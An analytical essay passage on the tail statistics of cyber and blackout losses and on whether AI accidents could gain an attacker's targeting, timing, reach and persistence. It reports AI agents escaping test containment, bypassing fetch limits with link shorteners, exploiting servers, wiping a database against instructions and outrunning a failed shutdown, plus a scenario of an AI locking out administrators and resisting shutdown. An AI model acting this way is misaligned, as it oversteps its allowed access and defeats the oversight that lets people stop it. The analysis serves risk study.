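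An error of 0.1 in α greatly changes the estimated size of the largest losses. The largest of 1,000 losses is typically about 5,600 times the smallest if α = 0.8, and 100,000 times the smallest if α = 0.6.

Eling and colleagues found α between 0.6 and 0.7 in studies of financial losses from cyber events, according to Chen and Wang. One of these studies used 1,579 incidents from a database of operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems. Chen and Wang also summarise Moscadelli's 2004 study of operational losses at banks, which found values from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, though only two by more than the statistical error.

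Neither set of results shows whether accidents or attacks have the heavier tail, because both mix accidents with deliberate harm. A bank's operational losses, for example, include fraud by its staff as well as payments sent to the wrong account.

Dacorogna and colleagues found a lighter tail in a sample made up almost entirely of crimes. They analysed 60,985 damage reports from cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie between 2015 and 2019 and estimated α at 1.24, which implies a finite average loss. Most complaints concerned fraud. Many victims were individuals or small firms, which cannot lose billions, and this may explain part of the difference from the other studies.

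The estimate's narrow range, 1.21 to 1.26, reflects only how much the result changed when a tenth of the data was left out at a time. Other standard methods applied to the same complaints gave values from about 1.0 to 1.6. The choice of method therefore changed the estimate far more than leaving out data did, and it could even determine whether the average loss looked safely finite.

Chen and Wang's survey allows a rough comparison outside computing. Losses have an α of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and 0.65 for frauds detected inside companies. Unintended cost overruns on information technology projects can have an α of 1 or less, and so can the sizes of wars. These figures don't support a general rule that deliberate harm has the heavier tail.

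### Malicious and accidental losses in one database

A fairer test would compare accidents and attacks recorded by the same people in the same way. The best available source is a commercial database from Advisen, a company that supplies data to insurers. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used 3,792 losses from this database, dating from 2008 to 2020. Three of the database's event types are clearly accidental: errors in configuring or installing systems, errors in processing transactions, and unintended disclosure of data.

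Malavasi and colleagues fitted a single model to the largest 41 per cent of the losses, allowing α to vary with the type of event and the victim's size, industry and location. They published the effect of each type on the logarithm of α. From these effects one can work out how the tails of different types compare, with malicious data breaches set at 1:

| Type of event | Cause | Losses recorded | Average loss | Median loss | α relative to malicious breaches |
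|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network or website disruption | Attack | 159 | $21.2 million | $0.18 million | 0.78 |
| Processing errors | Accident | 39 | $86.4 million | $2.60 million | 0.81 |
| Configuration errors | Accident | 57 | $18.8 million | $0.82 million | 0.82 |
| Malicious data breach | Attack | 719 | $24.9 million | $0.53 million | 1 |
| Phishing and similar deception | Attack | 179 | $8.9 million | $0.55 million | 1.15 |
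| Cyber extortion | Attack | 110 | $0.6 million | $0.01 million | 1.37 |
| Unintended disclosure of data | Accident | 175 | $1.5 million | $0.12 million | 2.04 |

The two types of loss closest to an engineering failure have slightly heavier tails than malicious breaches and slightly lighter ones than network attacks, but these differences are too small to distinguish from estimation error. Even if the power law were exactly right and every loss belonged to the tail, an estimate of α from n losses would have a relative error of about 1/√n, which is 13 per cent for 57 losses and 16 per cent for 39. Statisticians usually want a gap of at least twice the error. The estimates for the two types differ from the estimate for malicious breaches by 18 and 19 per cent, and from the estimate for network attacks by only about 5 per cent.

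Unintended disclosure seems to have a lighter tail than malicious breaches, since a twofold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible reason is that thieves look for valuable records, while careless employees expose whatever is at hand. But this difference may not apply to engineering failures, because a bad update to a control system has little in common with emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong person.

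Malavasi and colleagues also ran a formal test and concluded that the types cannot be told apart in the tail, but the test supports this less than it seems to. It compared one model for all types with a separate model for each, and the single model already let every type have its own α. The test therefore shows that two ways of fitting the data work about equally well, not that the tails are the same. The small number of accidents is a better reason for doubt.

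Their Hill estimates of the tail index α are mostly below 0.5 for both accidents and attacks, which would mean an extraordinarily heavy tail. Figures from another study of the same database, by an overlapping team, suggest that this is too low for the largest losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,667 losses, of which about 65 (1.4 per cent) exceeded $100 million and about eight (0.17 per cent) exceeded $1 billion. If α were 0.5, roughly 21 of the 65 should have exceeded $1 billion. The actual count implies an α of about 0.9, though with only eight events anything from 0.7 to 1.4 is plausible.

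The tail is still heavy. The average loss was about 160 times the median, and the largest 0.5 per cent of losses, roughly 23 events, cost about as much as all the others combined. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024), which used a later version of the database with 165,545 events, found signs of extreme losses in every type of event.

### Blackout sizes

Blackouts provide a much better record of accidents, because weather, worn equipment and human error cause nearly all of them. Researchers measure their size by the power lost, the energy that customers did not receive, or the time to restore supply. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects earlier results. The exponents appear to describe the density, so α is one lower:

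| Record | Measure | Published exponent | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy not supplied | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Europe, seven years | Energy not supplied | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Europe, seven years | Power lost | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Norway | Power lost | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Bonneville Power Administration, north-western United States, 14 years | Restoration time | 1.84 | 0.84 |

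Taken at face value, the estimates imply that these accidents have tails about as heavy as those of cyber losses. But researchers disagree about whether blackouts follow a power law. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) dismissed most earlier work as statistically poor and its results as untrustworthy. In the European data, a power law described only the largest 15 per cent of events by energy, fewer than 10 per cent by power lost, and 17 per cent by restoration time. The fit for power lost used 57 events, no more than the number of configuration errors in the Advisen data.

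*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) accepts the power law but not the lowest estimates of α. Fitting the curve to all blackouts, including small ones, gives an α below 1, whereas methods that concentrate on the tail clearly indicate a finite average. The paper suggests that the power law comes from city sizes, which roughly follow one too. When a cascade cuts off part of a grid, the size of the blackout depends mostly on the largest city in that part. The paper's model reproduced this pattern on artificial networks and on the German transmission grid.

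If this explanation is right, the cause of a blackout may have little effect on the tail. A faulty setting that disconnected the same lines as a saboteur would cut off the same cities. An attacker could still choose the lines that serve the most people, but the largest possible blackout would be the same for accidents and attacks.

A blackout can affect no more than all of a grid's customers, but there is no obvious limit to how long it can last. The restoration times from Bonneville have an α below 1, and the largest are somewhat more extreme than even the fitted curve predicts. This suggests that average repair times are a poor guide to the longest ones. Most of these outages were probably far smaller than a national collapse, though, so they cannot show how long a black start would take.

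### What the fits can bear

The most obvious weakness is the lack of data. Distinguishing an α of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with reasonable confidence would require about 450 tail losses in each group. If the tail is only the largest 5 per cent of losses, that means about 9,000 recorded losses from accidents and another 9,000 from attacks. The Advisen sample has 96 losses from configuration and processing errors combined.

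A few records can also change the median of a small sample substantially. Shevchenko and colleagues recorded 44 losses from processing errors, while Malavasi and colleagues had 39, partly because they needed details about each company. With the five extra losses, the median fell from $2.6 million to $0.66 million.

Missing data could bias the results as well as make them less precise. Only 3.5 per cent of the 132,126 events in the database have a recorded loss. If large losses are more likely to be recorded than small ones, the tail will look heavier than it is. For example, if the true α is 1 and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss 1.6 times as likely to be recorded, the recorded losses will have an α of 0.8. The bias may differ between accidents and attacks, because many laws require companies to disclose stolen personal data, while a firm that breaks its own billing system can often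 avoid disclosing the loss.

Advisen's data also mostly describe losses to single organisations, so a fault that cost 5,000 companies $1 million each could appear as thousands of modest losses instead of one loss of $5 billion. The database has a category for disruptions too widespread to assign to individual victims, but it contains only one loss, of $390,000. A separate category for widespread hacking and identity theft contains 11 losses, averaging $469 million. The record is therefore weakest for the accidents that matter most here, in which one error reaches many organisations. Johansmeyer's list adds up losses across victims, but it contains only one accident.

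Physical and economic limits must cut the tail off somewhere. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest data losses grew with the size of the organisation, so that one with ten times as many employees could lose about 20 times as many records. When α is below 1, the average loss depends heavily on where the limit lies. If α = 0.7 and no loss can exceed a million times m, the average loss is 208 times m. Raising the limit tenfold doubles the average to 417 times m. We can learn almost nothing about the limit from past losses unless some have already reached it. For a faulty update, the limit depends on how many customers receive the same file and what their computers control. Engineers can investigate both directly.

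The data only loosely constrain how often a national catastrophe would occur. Eight losses above $1 billion in 13 years, followed by a power law with α = 0.9, would imply a loss above $100 billion about once a century. With α = 0.7 it would occur about every 40 years, and with α = 1.4 about every 1,000 years. All three values are compatible with the record. The estimates also assume that the power law holds up to $100 billion, which is doubtful for losses to single companies, since few have that much to lose.

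Nearly all of these data come from before AI wrote much code. That would matter less if the shape of the tail stayed the same as technology changed, and some evidence suggests it does. Maillart and Sornette found a stable α through years of rapid growth, and Dacorogna and colleagues found no clear trend in the largest French losses over almost four years. Malavasi and colleagues found that some types of loss appeared to change over time in one analysis, but that a constant α was enough in another. None of these studies covers a change as large as the move to AI-written software.

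The largest accident tends to grow with the number of accidents, even if α stays constant. If AI multiplied the number of accidents by ten, the largest would typically grow about sevenfold with α = 1.2 and 27-fold with α = 0.7. If AI cut the number of accidents from 10,000 to 1,000 but lowered α from 1.2 to 0.9, the largest would cost about 2,200 times m, the same as before.

### Adding scenarios to the record

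If the loss record is too short and too old, analysts can add events that have not happened yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure to do this for advanced AI risks. The procedure is meant to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

Their model is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government described to insurers a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specified the time of day, amount of explosive and wind direction, and asked them to estimate their losses. No such attack had ever happened, but the scenario was specific enough for insurers to price.

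Under the proposal, one group writes a scenario and a separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and its cost. An agency then combines their figures with the observed record, publishes the result and commissions another scenario. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected yearly loss = (λ₁ × ξ₁) + (λ₂ × ξ₂)

where λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event (a different use of ξ from that of Dacorogna and colleagues). The first pair describes observed events and the second describes imagined ones.

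Suppose the record contains one $5 billion software accident per decade, an average of $0.5 billion a year. Suppose underwriters also estimate a one in 500 chance each year that a faulty update blacks out much of a country for weeks, causing a $200 billion loss. That scenario adds $0.4 billion to the expected annual loss, so an analyst who used only the record would miss 44 per cent of the total. But if the underwriters' probability were ten times too high or too low, the scenario should have added $0.04 billion or $4 billion, and no one could detect the mistake from the record.

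The most useful part of the proposal is keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters apart. People who write disaster stories tend to find them convincing, but underwriters can give a frightening story a probability close to zero. A good scenario also shows a step where someone could have prevented the disaster, so it may be worth writing even if nobody trusts the probability.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Writers may favour vivid events or those that resemble past ones, real disasters can trigger one another, and published scenarios could help attackers. The mathematics also assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. That seems optimistic, because experts who share training and data may all be wrong in the same direction.

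A more basic problem is that the model assumes a finite average loss. If α is 1 or less, as many of the fits suggest, ξ has no finite value, and the estimate could keep growing as writers imagine larger disasters. An agency could avoid this problem by setting a ceiling on engineering grounds, or by replacing the average with the chances of a loss exceeding $1 billion and $100 billion, which are defined for any α.

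Most of the paper's worked examples are attacks, including one in which a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The procedure would work equally well for accidents, and it could allow a more direct comparison of the two than the loss records do. An agency could give underwriters two versions of the same blackout, one caused by a faulty update and one by an intruder, and ask for the probability, length and cost of each.

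## What an attacker adds, and whether an AI accident can supply it

An insurer would probably expect a blackout caused by a break-in to cost more than one caused by a faulty update, because an intruder can choose which equipment to hit, wait for the worst possible day, strike many sites at once and sabotage the repairs. A faulty update has no plan behind it, but it can still hit important equipment on a bad day by chance. An AI agent that goes wrong might have more of an intruder's advantages than a faulty update does.

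### Random and targeted damage

Choosing a target helps most when some targets matter far more than others. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared networks where every node has about the same number of links with "scale-free" networks, where most nodes have only one or two links and a few hubs have many. They removed nodes at random to imitate errors, or started with the best-connected nodes to imitate an attack, and measured how many links, on average, separated the surviving nodes.

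In the evenly connected network, removing the best-connected nodes did about as much damage as removing nodes at random. In a scale-free network of 10,000 nodes, removing 5 per cent at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes showed the same pattern. Removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the average distance, and at about 3 per cent the network broke into fragments. Random errors do little harm because most nodes have few links, and losing one of those hardly affects the network.

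This result assumes that errors occur independently. Suppose a network has ten hubs and each node has a 5 per cent chance of failing. The chance that at least one hub fails is 40 per cent, but the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten hubs run the same faulty program, a single error can disable them all and do the same damage as an attacker who targeted them.

Power grids fit this kind of model poorly. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested it on 40 areas of the eastern American grid. They simulated how power shifts to other lines when a node fails, disconnected the lines that overloaded, and cut off customers until supply matched demand. They then compared the size of each blackout with a simpler measure, the share of generators that an average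 node could no longer reach. The correlation was only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Many failures that left more than 90 per cent of the connections to generators intact still caused very large blackouts.

Targeting still made a large difference in the more realistic simulation. Losing the ten busiest nodes cut off 72 per cent of an area's demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten least busy. The areas had between 336 and 1,473 nodes, so losing at most 3 per cent of them at random was enough to cut off a fifth of the demand, whereas random losses of that size had no visible effect in the scale-free networks. On these figures, an attacker's choice of target makes a blackout three or four times larger than random failure would, well short of the hundredfold difference between a serious incident and a national catastrophe.

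### An attack that costs $100 billion

The blackout that GovAI associated with a $100 billion loss, 100 million people without power for a week, comes from a study of a hypothetical attack on the American grid. GovAI concluded that such an attack would be four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, at less than 60,000 person-days, gives a similar ratio. Accidents have come much closer to GovAI's scenario:

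| Blackout | Cause | Person-days without power |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Attack | Under 60,000 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Accident | 23 million |
| United States and Canada, 2003 | Accident | 75 million |
| India, July 2012 | Accident | 100 to 300 million |
| GovAI's scenario | Attack | 700 million |

The Indian figure is a rough estimate that assumes 600 million people were without power for between four and twelve hours on average. An outage in India also costs far less per person than one in the United States, and no software error alone caused any of these accidents. Still, ordinary faults and mistakes have so far done over a thousand times more damage to grids than hackers.

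Attackers may be capable of more than this record shows. According to GovAI, the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside open conflict. GovAI found that other attackers are limited mainly by coordination, not by any single technical obstacle, because they would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

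GovAI therefore advises against using the $100 billion scenario to decide when expensive precautions should begin. An AI system that enabled unskilled people to carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier and thinks it might make a more useful warning threshold.

Fear of retaliation may limit the size of an attack as well as its likelihood. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state that wants to be able to black out a large part of the American grid in a future crisis. The state's planners aim for billions of dollars of damage, but not enough to make retaliation certain. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, said in Axios' *The Big One* that he expects a major attack to concentrate on a few targets or one industry, because using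 the best tools on everything would waste them.

Some of the experts did not find this reassuring. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, perhaps within one to five years.

### Why accidents might still be worse

Neither restraint applies to accidents, and no planner keeps their damage below the level that would start a war. The engineers who make the mistakes already have access to the systems. Accidents are also far more common than attacks, and the loss records don't show that a smaller share of them cause extreme losses.

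*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) acknowledges the concern about AI agents that break into networks with little supervision, but suggests that a simple error in AI-generated code could do even more harm, citing the CrowdStrike failure. The comparison was reasonable in 2024, when agents were mediocre hackers. It is less convincing now that agents have broken into real companies' systems during tests, but the CrowdStrike update still did far more damage than agents have.

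Accidents also tend to happen when systems are under stress, because a heat wave or a surge in traffic pushes software outside the conditions its engineers planned for and tested.

All this makes accidents frequent and unrestrained, but not necessarily enormous. Thousands of software faults occur every day and hardly anyone notices, because nothing directs them at important equipment or keeps them going after someone finds them. To become a national catastrophe, an accident would need at least some of an attacker's advantages, such as targeting and persistence.

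### Benign and malign failures

Whether an AI accident could have those advantages depends on the kind of failure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes *benign* failures from *malign* ones. In a benign failure, the system does its job badly, for example by misreading a sensor or writing a wrong line of code. In a malign failure, it works competently towards something its operators don't want.

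The distinction affects how much safeguards help. A second check will usually catch a wrong number, since nothing about the number helps it get past the check, but a system that is searching for a way past may find one. On a broad reading, an agent that works around a lock because the lock is in the way of its task is already a mild case of malign behavior, since "malign" doesn't imply hatred or a plan to do harm.

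Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separate misalignment from "pure malfunctions" in much the same way. They argue that pure malfunctions might occur even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right aims. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such an agent misunderstood the instruction or overrode it.

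Benign and malign failures both count as accidents, but a benign failure can have an attacker's advantages only by luck or because of how people have connected their systems. In a malign failure, the AI's own competence could provide those advantages.

### Choosing a target

An accidental failure can hit an important target because important software has many users. An attacker who wanted to disrupt daily life might have chosen targets much like CrowdStrike's customers.

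AI agents have also reached targets that nobody gave them. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities.

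Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Several powerful models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models in both companies' tests were supposed to be hacking something, so these incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of how an agent would behave in ordinary work.

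Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers a wider range of tasks. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude, Anthropic's AI model:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
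- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages it could fetch.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic reported that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

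In most of these cases the agent seems to have gone after whatever would help with its task, such as a piece of data. A saboteur looks for the targets that would do the most damage, which are only sometimes the same ones. Thousands of people may depend on a server that holds valuable data, but an agent that needs the data for its task has no reason to switch the server off. It might still overload the server or delete something by mistake.

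The overlap would be greater if the agent ran critical equipment. A system that had to correct a large grid imbalance quickly would tend to act on the busiest lines and substations, because one action there moves the most power. If it had misjudged the imbalance, its mistake would affect the nodes whose loss did the most damage in the simulations by Hines and colleagues. So an AI accident can involve something like a choice of target, but mostly because of where people have deployed the system.

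### Choosing a moment

An attacker gains an advantage by waiting until a system is under strain. Suppose a grid is close to collapse for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. An attacker who has already broken in can wait for one of those hours and needs only one attempt.

If accidents are frequent enough, one can happen at a bad time without anyone choosing the moment. If the same grid has 20 serious software faults a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within those 88 hours is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). But faults don't occur at random times. If a fault is ten times as likely in each of those hours of stress as in a normal hour, about 9 per cent of faults will fall within them, and the chance of at least one in a given year rises to about 85 per cent.

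The tenfold figure is only an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect some increase. Heavy loads expose hidden flaws, as they did with Microsoft's July fix, and an AI model has few examples of extreme conditions in its training data. Tired staff also make more mistakes.

Many companies forbid non-urgent software changes during storms, holidays and other critical periods, and utilities put extra people on duty. These precautions should prevent many new mistakes, but they don't remove a flaw that has been in the code for months.

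In a malign failure, a system that expected people to correct it could in principle wait, behaving well while they were watching. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic look more like agents taking an opening as soon as they found one, which makes them easier to catch.

### Striking many places at once

Accidents gain this advantage more easily than the other three. Attackers are limited mainly by the need to coordinate, which is hardly a problem for a supplier whose update system already reaches every customer. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, crashed about 109,000 computers a minute.

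AI agents add a second route. If 500 utilities run copies of the same agent, a situation that misleads one copy may mislead all of them. The copies would make the mistake at the same time only if they met the situation at the same time. A misread maintenance manual would cause scattered failures over months, but a continent-wide cold spell, a corrupted price feed or an unusual date could mislead hundreds of copies in the same hour.

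A third route is software that copies itself. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly. When it reached a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there, and usually stopped if it found one. But an administrator could have kept the program out by faking a running copy, so Morris made it continue one time in seven even when it found one.

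One in seven was far too often, because a computer that the worm reached 70 more times would run about ten extra copies. Machines across the country slowed until they were useless. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a guess. A friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that few administrators saw them in time. Most sites had recovered within a few days.

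A court convicted Morris, and an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to gain unauthorised access, but not that he meant to do damage. By the definitions used here, the break-in was deliberate, but most of the damage was an accident caused by one badly chosen number. An AI agent that could start other agents might make the same error even if the person who set it up broke no law. For example, it might launch a new helper whenever a task ran slowly, and each helper would slow every other task, causing it to launch more.

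But the Morris worm also shows that a widespread failure can do limited damage. It reached a larger share of the world's networked computers than CrowdStrike's update did, yet it caused only a few days of disruption because it destroyed nothing and administrators could remove it. The loss depends on how long a failure lasts as well as how many computers it hits at once.

### Resisting repair

An attacker can prolong an outage. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that he worries about adversaries who cut the power and also disable the backup systems that operators need for recovery. Attackers can return after operators have cleaned the infected machines, or hide so well that nobody trusts a repaired system.

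Most accidents have nothing comparable. A bug may damage backups, but it doesn't come back once engineers have removed it from every copy. The people who caused the failure usually know what they changed, and they want to help. This is probably the main reason software accidents have ended in days.

An AI agent could weaken this advantage, as an incident at OpenAI in September 2026 partly illustrates. A model in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*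 (2026) also describes the shutdown failure. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October.

A broken stop mechanism causes the same delay as a model that resists being shut down, although the two failures are different and a conversation with a chatbot harms nobody. One company detected a dangerous action within 15 minutes, which is quick, but took ten times as long to stop it.

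OpenAI has since rebuilt that part of its defences. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection, from isolated training environments to monitoring after release, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down, which directly addresses what went wrong in September.

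According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier now watches for models that probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly have internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's standard isolation software. It did find that staff had made errors in setting up that software and that models had used them, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

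These measures should make a long-running accident inside an AI company much less likely, but they would help less at a power company. Control Room covers OpenAI's own research computers, not a customer's control room, and 35 seconds is slow for a power grid. In 2025, the grid in central and southern Chile collapsed in about four seconds. To protect equipment that can fail that fast, an operator has to limit in advance what the agent can do, because nobody could stop it in time.

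### A security system that locks people out

Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote a scenario in 2025 in which an AI accident has this last advantage in full. Companies quickly adopt an AI security system because it reduces incidents, and by 2027 it runs across many sectors. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security. It classifies slow human responses as a risk, locks administrators out and tightens access until hospitals, ports and banks can barely function. It treats attempts to shut it down as threats. Organisations try to remove it, but it is present in backups and in firmware, the basic software inside devices, so recovery is slow and the United States asks for foreign aid.

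Nobody in the story intends harm, so it is an accident. It is malign in Christiano's sense because the system competently pursues the wrong objective.

Stix and colleagues estimated the loss at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, 87 per cent of the island's annual output, and they got the upper figure by applying that percentage to American output of $29.18 trillion. They got the lower figure by scaling up Hurricane Sandy's effect on 22 million people in New York and New Jersey to the whole country.

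The central estimate, 46 per cent of everything the United States produces in a year, is almost certainly too high. Much of the cost of both hurricanes was for wrecked houses, roads and power lines. The security system in the story wrecks none of those, though owners might have to replace devices with corrupted firmware. The estimate is also a simple average of two figures that differ by a factor of 20, so it depends almost entirely on the larger one. A geometric mean would give $5.7 trillion. If we assume instead that the lockout reduced national output by 10 per cent for three months, the loss would be about $730 billion, which is still seven times the threshold for a national catastrophe.

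In another scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, AI systems that optimise energy use cause longer and longer blackouts and finally block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They priced each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, which gave a total loss of $0.8 to $3.7 trillion. Americans use about 31 kilowatt-hours per person per day, so these prices equal $310 to $470 per person per day without power, two to three times the $143 implied by GovAI's figures. At $143, the American part of the loss would be roughly $220 to $660 billion.

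Whether such an accident could happen is more doubtful than how large the loss would be. It is realistic that an AI system would have the necessary access, because companies already give security software deep control over their computers, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Some AI agents already work around restrictions, so a system that works around a shutdown command is more plausible now than when Kalra and Boudreaux wrote.

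Persistence is the hard part of this scenario. The system would have to revoke its own administrators' rights, reach the backups, survive in firmware and do all this at thousands of organisations before any of them noticed. An organisation could recover if it had one clean copy on a disconnected disk, or a rule that no AI system can remove the last human administrator. Stix and colleagues recommend similar precautions. They would give an AI system only the permissions its task requires, and consider what else each of its tools might make possible.

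The precautions cost little, but they are easy to neglect while a system works well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a barrier between an attacker and the machinery, and as a way to recover during and after an attack. A company that replaces those operators with AI loses both, and would find it harder to recover even from an ordinary accident.

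### An attacker who loses control

An accident could also gain the four advantages from an attacker who had prepared a strike but never meant to launch it. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, told Axios that a state that had broken into the systems behind food and water supplies might accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent there. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already gained access to American critical infrastructure.

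Such an outage would resemble the one caused by the Morris worm, in that a deliberate break-in would cause unintended damage. It could be far worse, because a state would have chosen its targets carefully, gained access to many of them and perhaps prepared to obstruct repairs. Fear of retaliation normally restrains a state, but it would not restrain an agent that had stopped following orders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that a growing number of attacks could by itself make accidental catastrophes more likely.

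There are two reasons to doubt this. A state that has spent years gaining secret access has little reason to leave an unpredictable agent in charge of it, since a small mistake could expose the whole operation. Planners who want to keep a strike below a certain size also need predictable tools. But OpenAI and Anthropic wanted predictable behaviour too, and their agents still reached systems they should not have touched.

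The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Nakasone expects the United States to respond to an attack on its infrastructure, possibly outside cyberspace as well. If a government's AI agent shut off an American city's water by mistake, that government would have to convince Washington that it had not ordered the shutoff, while admitting that it had put the agent in the water system.
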